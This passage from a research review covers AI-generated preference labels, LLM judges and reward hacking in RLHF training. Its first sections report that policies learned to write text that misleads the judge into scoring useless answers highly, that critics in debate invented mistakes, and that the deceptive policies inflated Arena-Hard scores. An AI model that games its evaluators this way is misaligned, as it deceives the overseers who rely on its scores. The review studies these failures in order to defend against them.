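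The policies exploited every judge that answered without reasoning. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, as in the 2022 experiments. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty with the largest judge, and none prevented the fall.

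Judges that had learned the reasoning gave very different results. Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions kept improving by gpt-oss-120b's scores, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The 1.7-billion-parameter version only made the decline less severe. Liu and colleagues then varied the recipe to find out what made the difference. They measured each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 at chance level:

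| Judge | Agreement | Policies' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, learned long reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, learned long reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, learned medium reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 8B, learned short reasoning | 79.9 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning without examples to copy | 86.0 | Low |

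The rubrics, lists of criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt, gave the 14-billion-parameter judge the highest agreement of all, but the policies still exploited it. The length of the reasoning mattered a great deal (the long version averaged 982 tokens, the medium one 200 and the short one 43). Having gpt-oss-120b's reasoning to copy also mattered a great deal, since a judge that developed its own reasoning through reinforcement learning was no safer than one that didn't reason.

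A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on the fixed set did not reliably predict how well the policies trained with it would do. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, yet its policies did far better. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) also found, in experiments on mathematics, that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test did not predict whether a policy would exploit the judge. It recommends auditing both the judge and the policy before training.

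### What the highly rated policies were doing

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, a small judge taught to reason like a strong one, earned these high scores even though it had stopped doing what users asked. It wrote text that misled the judge about what a good response would be, so that a useless answer received a high score. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of its answers, and all of them used this strategy. The judge's instructions already included a warning about answers crafted to win a high score, and adding warnings about this particular trick did not help.

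The policy was never scored by gpt-oss-120b during training. It learned to exploit the weakness by training against a small judge that had learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The small judge may have copied the weakness along with the reasoning. Alternatively, reasoning may have protected the small judge from simple tricks, so the policy learned only tricks good enough to fool both judges. The evidence favours the first explanation, because policies also exploited judges that had developed their own reasoning, but gpt-oss-120b still marked those responses down.

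This creates a tradeoff for anyone using a strong judge's labels to train a weaker judge. A weaker judge that learns only the scores has weaknesses that the strong judge doesn't share, so the strong judge can catch a policy that exploits them. Learning the reasoning too makes the weaker judge a better substitute, but it also makes the strong judge worse at catching such policies. Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges did worse, but their gold-standard judge gave no reasoning. In both experiments, the highest-rated policies were trained with judges that worked the same way as the evaluator.

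The experiment used only one strong judge, so it can't show whether a stronger one would have passed on fewer weaknesses. Current frontier models are far more capable than gpt-oss-120b and might resist this trick, but they might also have weaknesses that take a longer training run to find.

### Debate as a defence

A developer can help a weak judge instead of replacing it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a policy model, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, solve a mathematics problem and then criticize the solution. A smaller, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then decided whether the final answer was right. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

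The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the policy earned a reward of 0.75 as solver and 0.25 as critic. A useful critic therefore had to lower the solver's reward, which made it harder for a persuasive but wrong solution to succeed. The researchers used true answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that trained on them.

Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained text meant to influence the judge. The judge's own written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

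$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who needs an AI judge usually has no correct answers to check against and so can't reliably stop training at the peak.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, and the policy exploited it sooner. Adding a critique helped, and letting the solver reply helped more, bringing accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with a single critique. More debate can therefore make up for some of a judge's weakness. The researchers didn't test whether a stronger judge would have been a better use of the same computing power.

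Two of their side experiments are relevant to preference labels in general. In a preliminary test, they showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better. The policy exploited the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, even though judges are often more accurate when they compare answers directly. In the other experiment, the policy learned to exploit the judge sooner when they trained it on only a fifth of the problems, and this exploitation carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes the same errors on many different questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, even a few prompts on which the judge is easy to fool could spoil a large training run.

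Debate led to a different form of reward hacking. In early experiments the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words restored the balance, but it also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Even then the critic often quibbled over the wording of the problem, and with the weakened judge it invented mistakes. Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference, because attacking every solution earned more reward.

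The evidence is also fairly thin. Kenton and colleagues ran three training runs without a critic, four with one, and one on true answers. Debate took longer to train. They report that a similar study by Wells and colleagues found that debate gave higher accuracy but that the critic exploited the judge more. Mathematics has clear right answers that a critic can point to, so whether debate would protect a judge of essays or advice is an open question.

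### A benchmark that rewards the deception

Once a policy has learned to fool its judge, an automated evaluation may not catch it. Liu and colleagues entered two of their Llama 8B policies in Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. One policy had trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which scored answers singly. The other had trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge that compared answers in pairs, and it too had learned to deceive. The benchmark publishes scores with and without "style control", a correction for features such as length and formatting:

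| Model | Creative writing, corrected | Creative writing, uncorrected | Hard prompts, corrected | Hard prompts, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, pairwise judge | 90.8% | 99.2% | 86.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama 8B, single-answer judge | 89.6% | 85.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 89.3% | 86.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 88.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |

An old 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to mislead judges scored about as well as o3, one of the strongest models of 2025. Correcting for style lowered one policy's scores and raised the other's, but left both far too high. The correction can remove only the effects of features it measures, which don't include deception.

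GPT-4.1 differs from gpt-oss-120b, and Arena-Hard's prompts differ from those in training, so the tricks were fairly general. But both models come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses, so an evaluator from another developer might have been harder to fool. The policies built from the two Qwen models also scored lower on Arena-Hard, so the Llama results are a warning about what can happen rather than a typical outcome.

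### Evaluators that favour their relatives

An evaluation can mislead without any deception if the evaluator shares the training judge's preferences. Sharma and colleagues knowingly accepted this risk when they used GPT-4 both to label answers and to evaluate the policies. AI evaluators tend to prefer their own writing, and this self-preference can extend to models that learned from them.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this extended form. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models to imitate each set of answers. The same three large models then evaluated the resulting students against each other. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's 60% of the time, while Gemini prefers its own student 60% of the time. GPT-4o's student then wins 60% by one evaluator and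 40% by the other, an average of 50%. Its own teacher's figure is 20% above that average, and the same is true of Gemini's student. The leakage score is the mean of the two excesses, here 20%:

| Teachers that also acted as evaluators | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
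| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Biases of this size could easily reverse a comparison between two similar policies. The near-zero scores in the last row do not rule out bias, because the measure depends on disagreement between the two evaluators and would miss any preference that GPT-4o and Llama share.

Leakage can arise when the evaluator and the teacher are the same model, when one descends from the other, or when they belong to the same family. Li and colleagues found more leakage in the smallest students than in larger ones, perhaps because small models mostly pick up surface features such as format. Leakage also grew with the share of training data that came from the related teacher. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so an outsider may not know that two models are related.

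These figures come from students that imitated whole answers, so they don't transfer directly to policies trained on preference labels. A policy that learns from a judge's labels is never trained on the judge's own writing, which should weaken the effect. But its training rewards what the judge prefers, so an evaluator with the same preferences should favour it even if its style is quite different from the judge's.

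### Correcting for length

Length is the best-known preference that judges and evaluators share. A common correction estimates how much of a win comes from it:

$$P(\text{policy's answer wins}) = \sigma(q + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is how much longer the policy's answer is than its opponent's, $\gamma$ is how strongly the evaluator favors length, and $q$ is everything else that affects the evaluator's choice. Setting $\ell$ to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. If a policy writes answers of ordinary quality, so that $q = 0$, but long enough to make $\gamma\ell = 0.85$, its win rate is 70% before the correction and 50% after. AlpacaEval 2, one of the benchmarks Li and colleagues used, corrects for length, but leakage scores on it still reached 19.8%.

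The correction can also remove too much, since some longer answers are better because they contain more. It also adjusts only the evaluation and leaves the policy unchanged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that building a length correction into training did not reduce reward hacking and may have made it worse.

### Making a comparison of judges trustworthy

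If one policy is trained with judge A and another with judge B, using only A to evaluate them gives A's policy an unfair advantage. Having both judges evaluate both policies exposes the problem, because each may give its own policy higher scores. A third evaluator from an unrelated model family can resolve the disagreement, ideally alongside human raters like those in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. This evaluator must also be unrelated to any model whose outputs were used to train A or B, so gpt-oss-120b is unsuitable if either judge was trained on its scores.

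Evaluators also need to read some of the answers themselves. Reading a few dozen from each policy would have exposed the deception that Arena-Hard rewarded, which no summary score revealed. Tasks with answers that a program can check add a measure that persuasive writing can't influence, although they cover only part of what users want.

Researchers should measure quality throughout training, because the policy trained with the stronger judge may become the better one only after the weaker judge's policy has passed its peak. Comparing the best checkpoints shows how good a policy each judge's labels can produce, but a developer without a trusted evaluator can't identify those checkpoints. Comparing policies after a fixed number of steps is closer to practice. Both comparisons are worth reporting, with checkpoints chosen by the same rule for each judge and win rates given before and after correcting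 for length.

A control run with correct rewards is useful wherever correct answers exist. Wang needed one to discover that the smallest policy barely improved even with perfect feedback, so its failure to improve under the judges didn't count against them. Repeated runs also matter, because with one run per judge, a researcher can't tell whether a weak judge or chance led the policy to an exploit.

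Human raters are the best safeguard against an evaluator that shares the training judge's preferences, but they can also be fooled. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human feedback made answers more convincing without making them correct.

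## AI labels compared with human preference data

Many of the experiments so far treat human verdicts as the standard for AI judges. Developers can also pay people to label the training data, but this is worthwhile only if the human labels produce a better policy than an AI judge's labels.

### The same pairs, labelled by people and by a model

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test. On three tasks, they trained one policy on labels from PaLM 2 Large and another on the original human labels for the same pairs. Human raters then assessed both policies:

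| Task and measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue, responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

When raters compared the policy trained on AI labels with the one trained on human labels, they preferred the AI-label policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, or 47% and 50% after correcting for length. The AI-label policy also gave half as many harmful responses (12% against 24%).

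The AI labels did this well even though, for helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on them matched 67.8% of held-out human choices, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on human labels. But the held-out choices came from the same dataset as the human training labels, so the second reward model could learn habits of those annotators that the later raters didn't share. Agreement with an existing human dataset can therefore understate how useful AI labels are.

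The human labels for dialogue also weren't the best people can produce. *HelpSteer3-Preference* counts their source, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022, among the early datasets with low-quality data. On another early dataset, built from Reddit, Lee and colleagues found that neither human nor AI labels improved the policy meaningfully after correcting for length.

Tao and Li's small trained judge also matched human labels, though this was measured mostly with a reward model's scores. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports a less favourable result for dialogue labelled with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Four people compared policies trained on the probe's labels with policies trained on 50,000 human labels. With DPO, the policies trained on human labels won 65% to 21% for Llama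 3.2 3B and 61% to 22% for Gemma 3 4B, with the rest ties. With identity preference optimization (IPO), a related method that doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, the policies trained on the probe's labels won. There were only 250 comparisons, or about 40 for each result. With DPO, the Llama policy trained on the probe's labels also did no better than one trained on random labels, so this is weak evidence against labels from a strong judge.

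### Equal budgets instead of equal numbers

Comparisons that use equal numbers of AI and human labels leave out the main advantage of AI labels, which is their lower price. Lee and colleagues estimated that a human label costs 67 cents and a GPT-4 label six cents. The human figure was based on Google's 2023 rate for annotators reading about 300 words, and excluded the cost of training the annotators.

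Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic conversations and two candidate answers to each, and Qwen3-32B chose the better answer by majority vote, with 32 votes per pair. A synthetic pair cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries, while the team priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30. A budget of $100 therefore bought 76 human pairs, or about 9,800 synthetic pairs for helpfulness and 5,200 for summaries. The team trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, using SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO.

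At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data. Most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars, after which it levelled off. A larger set of human data, 10,000 pairs costing $13,000, overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but never did so on summaries.

The helpfulness comparison gives a different result per pair than per dollar. For those two models, 10,000 human pairs did better than any amount of synthetic data up to about 98,000 pairs. Buying more synthetic data wouldn't have closed the gap, because helpfulness had already stopped improving as synthetic pairs were added.

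Training on a small human dataset could even make a model worse. The untrained Qwen 2.5 7B won 41% of comparisons with the reference summaries. After training on 230 human pairs it won 20%, and it needed about 6,000 pairs, costing $7,800, to recover its original win rate. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a little fine-tuning damages a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it.

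This experiment compares whole datasets, so it can't show whether the AI or human labels were better. The synthetic answers all came from one model, while the answers in HelpSteer3, the strongest human dataset for helpfulness, came from 17 models, some of them far larger. SFT on the preferred answers would pass those differences on to the trained model whether humans or an AI chose the answers.

The evaluator in *Human or Synthetic?* was also an AI model, gpt-oss-20b. In a check of only 50 comparisons per task, it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

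### Why simple mixtures disappoint

Simple mixtures of human and AI labels have not combined the advantages of both. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of label, the resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, but the difference was not significant. Banerjee and colleagues split a $13,000 budget between the two sources, with 95% to 99% going to human data. The mixtures almost always did worse than the better source alone. On summaries, Llama 3.1 8B won 52–56% of comparisons when trained on mixed data, 59% on human data and 72% on synthetic data.

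Pooling a small set of human labels with a much larger set of AI labels does little to correct the AI judge's biases. Suppose a judge prefers the longer answer in 65% of 100,000 pairs, while people would prefer it in 55%. Adding 1,000 human labels lowers the share of labels favoring the longer answer only from 65% to 64.9%.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to measure the bias instead. The judge also labels the pairs that people have labelled, and the difference between the two becomes a correction:

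$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI-labelled}} \ell(\hat z) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} w\,\big[\ell(\hat z) - \ell(z)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss for a pair, $\hat z$ is the judge's label and $z$ is the human label. The weight $w$ adjusts for any difference between the models that wrote the two sets of answers. In the example, the judge picks the longer answer 10 percentage points too often on the 1,000 shared pairs, so subtracting 10 points brings the estimate back to 55%.

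A more accurate judge makes this correction more precise. If the judge and the human annotators disagree on 15% of the shared pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 for the human labels alone. If they disagree on 30%, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge or give its labels less weight. The corrected estimate is as precise as the human labels alone at about 26% disagreement, which is roughly PaLM 2 Small's rate on summaries.

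Xia and colleagues report that their methods beat simple mixtures and performed nearly as well as training on clean labels for every pair. In some of their experiments, however, a model simulated the human labelers.

### Human labels as a guide for AI labelling

Human labels can also train or instruct the judge. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes training a reward model on 10,000 human-labelled pairs, then using it to label a broader set of synthetic pairs. NVIDIA had first used a prompted language model as the judge, but switched because the reward model was more accurate.

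In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied a more elaborate version to 40 million pairs. People carefully label a small set, which is used to test a reward model trained on AI labels. The system looks for unlabelled pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong, and several language models label them, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, the process continues without people. It keeps existing labels that match the predictions of the best reward model so far, and the language models decide the rest.

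The process kept 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Tests of a single round suggest that the human part mattered most. Filtering new data with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The help that annotators received made a large difference:

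| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting reward model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 |
| The same, with AI-written notes on what to look for | 72.1 |
| Full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Labels from people working without help improved the reward model only slightly more than labels from language models did. The large gain came from people who could look up facts and have an AI assistant run code, but made the final decision themselves. Human labels made this way involve a good deal of AI work, and they cost more than a quick choice between two answers.

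Reward model benchmark scores like these are poor predictors of the trained policy's quality. The paper acknowledges that its AI judges may have been too weak, so a current frontier judge might do better than 0.1 without human guidance.

### Training without human labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) removed people from the labelling altogether. Their method takes a pretrained model, before any post-training, and searches for a set of labels that fit together. It scores a set by

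$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labels}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others. For example, "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" make sense together if both are true, because they reflect the same idea of harmlessness. The second part penalizes contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A. The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or revises labels one at a time.

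They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and on two alternatives:

| Source of the training labels | Helpful and harmless answers | Truthfulness | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, or known correct answers | 65.5% | 92.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% | 81.9% | 75.1% |
| The model's own consistent labels | 68.0% | 90.9% | 77.0% |

The reference for the first column was the majority of four human labels, while the human training data had one label per pair. The model's own labels therefore predicted the majority better than individual annotators' labels did. GPT-4o's labels came last on all three tasks, although it had been through extensive post-training and the Llama models had not, so a more capable labeller doesn't always give better labels.

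Wen and colleagues then tested the method on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained one reward model on the pretrained model's own labels for 5,000 pairs and another on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, then used each to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. The two assistants had similar average scores. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. The researchers suspect the human labels were better in those last two areas.

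Those scores came from a reward model for Claude 4 Opus, which belongs to the same family and may share preferences with one of the two reward models, so a test with human raters would be more convincing. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applied the method to moral judgments and also found that the resulting reward model came close to one trained on human labels, with 71–75% accuracy.

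The method can find only concepts that the pretrained model already has. Wen and colleagues showed this with a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. Nothing about poetry in general suggests that preference, and the method did no better than guessing.

### When people define the right answer

Real preferences can be hard to guess. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer. They kept the question, answer and advertised product the same and changed only the position: before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Annotators compared two versions at a time on six criteria, such as how naturally the text read and which advertisement they would be more likely to click. They could call a tie. In half the comparisons, the advertisement carried a "sponsored" label.

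The researchers then asked eight frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to predict the human choices. They also trained Qwen3-8B on some of the human comparisons and tested it on the rest:

| Judge | With the "sponsored" label | Without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight frontier models | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on human choices | 50.5% | 55.8% |

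With three options, guessing would be right about a third of the time. The small model started out worse than all eight frontier models but ended up better than each of them. It also ended up better than a majority vote of the eight.

The frontier models' mistakes were systematic. People preferred an unlabelled advertisement late in the answer and a labelled one after it. With one exception, the models favoured the end in both cases. More labels from the same frontier judge, or labels from a different one, would probably have contained the same error.

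This is good evidence that general capability can't replace information about what people want. It is weaker evidence about how much that information improves a policy, because nobody trained a policy on the labels. With the "sponsored" label, the trained model led by only 2.4 points. The gap might also have been narrower if the frontier models had been given examples of human choices to learn from.

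### When correctness is the aim

In the advertising task, whether a placement is right depends only on whether people prefer it. But a proof or a program can be wrong even if every annotator likes it, so a strong judge can label these better than people do.

In Wen and colleagues' clearest example, which is artificial, the task was to say which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right 60% of the time, so a model trained on their labels would have learned their mistakes. A model trained on its own consistent labels reached 80%, about the same as one trained on the correct answers.

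Even careful human labels can reflect more than correctness. *HelpSteer3-Preference* asked the programmers who labelled its code to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked. A reward model trained only on their labels chose the correct program in 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding pairs, barely better than chance. The labels weren't necessarily bad, since working programmers also care about readable code, which JudgeBench doesn't measure.

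Judges that reason have an advantage on JudgeBench that human preference data may not provide. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 80.0%, while OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 86.2% and judged every coding pair correctly.

In the results for Claude 4 Sonnet, human labels produced a better assistant than AI labels did for mathematics and coding, so AI labels are not always better on such tasks. Expert annotators who check their work can still outperform a model that only looks for consistency.

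If a program can check the answer, a developer may not need preference labels for correctness. In *Tülu 3*, reinforcement learning with automatic checks raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from 84.3% to 87.6%. Adding a reward model's scores to the checks gave worse and noisier results.

### Careless annotators and real disagreement

Human labels contain mistakes and differences of opinion, and from a single label it is impossible to tell which is which. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider labels from ordinary users, who know what they wanted from their own prompts but may click without reading. They model the chance that a user picks model A's answer over model B's as

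$$P(\text{picks A}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

where $p$ is the share of people who would prefer A and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If A is the stronger model and $p$ is 70%, a fully attentive user picks it 70% of the time, a half-attentive one 60% and a careless one 50%. A developer can therefore estimate each user's attentiveness from past choices and drop the labels of careless users.

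However, an attentive user who likes the weaker model's style also looks careless. Cai and Li assume in their main analysis that A would win equally often with every user. They suggest grouping users when that isn't true.

Filtering by agreement has a similar effect. *HelpSteer3-Preference* had three to five people label each pair, kept the three labels that agreed most and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. This removes errors, but also questions on which people really disagree. The remaining labels agree closely partly because of the filter.

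An AI judge can erase disagreement more completely than human labels do. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one. Labels from many individuals would teach a reward model to score the short answer only slightly higher, as would soft labels of 0.6 and 0.4. A judge that always agrees with the majority would pick the short answer every time, and the gap between the scores would keep growing during training. Xia and colleagues note that DPO can overfit such one-sided labels and override the KL penalty. Soft labels from the judge would help only if its probabilities matched the share of people who prefer each answer.

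It is also unclear whose majority the judge represents. Wen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's labels did no better than ordinary human ones on helpfulness because the human data used in its post-training limits it. If so, its labels reflect the preferences of annotators whom a developer using them never chose and can't identify. The problem would remain without human labels, since Wen and colleagues expect that people would still have to write the principles a model should follow and check that it interprets them as intended.
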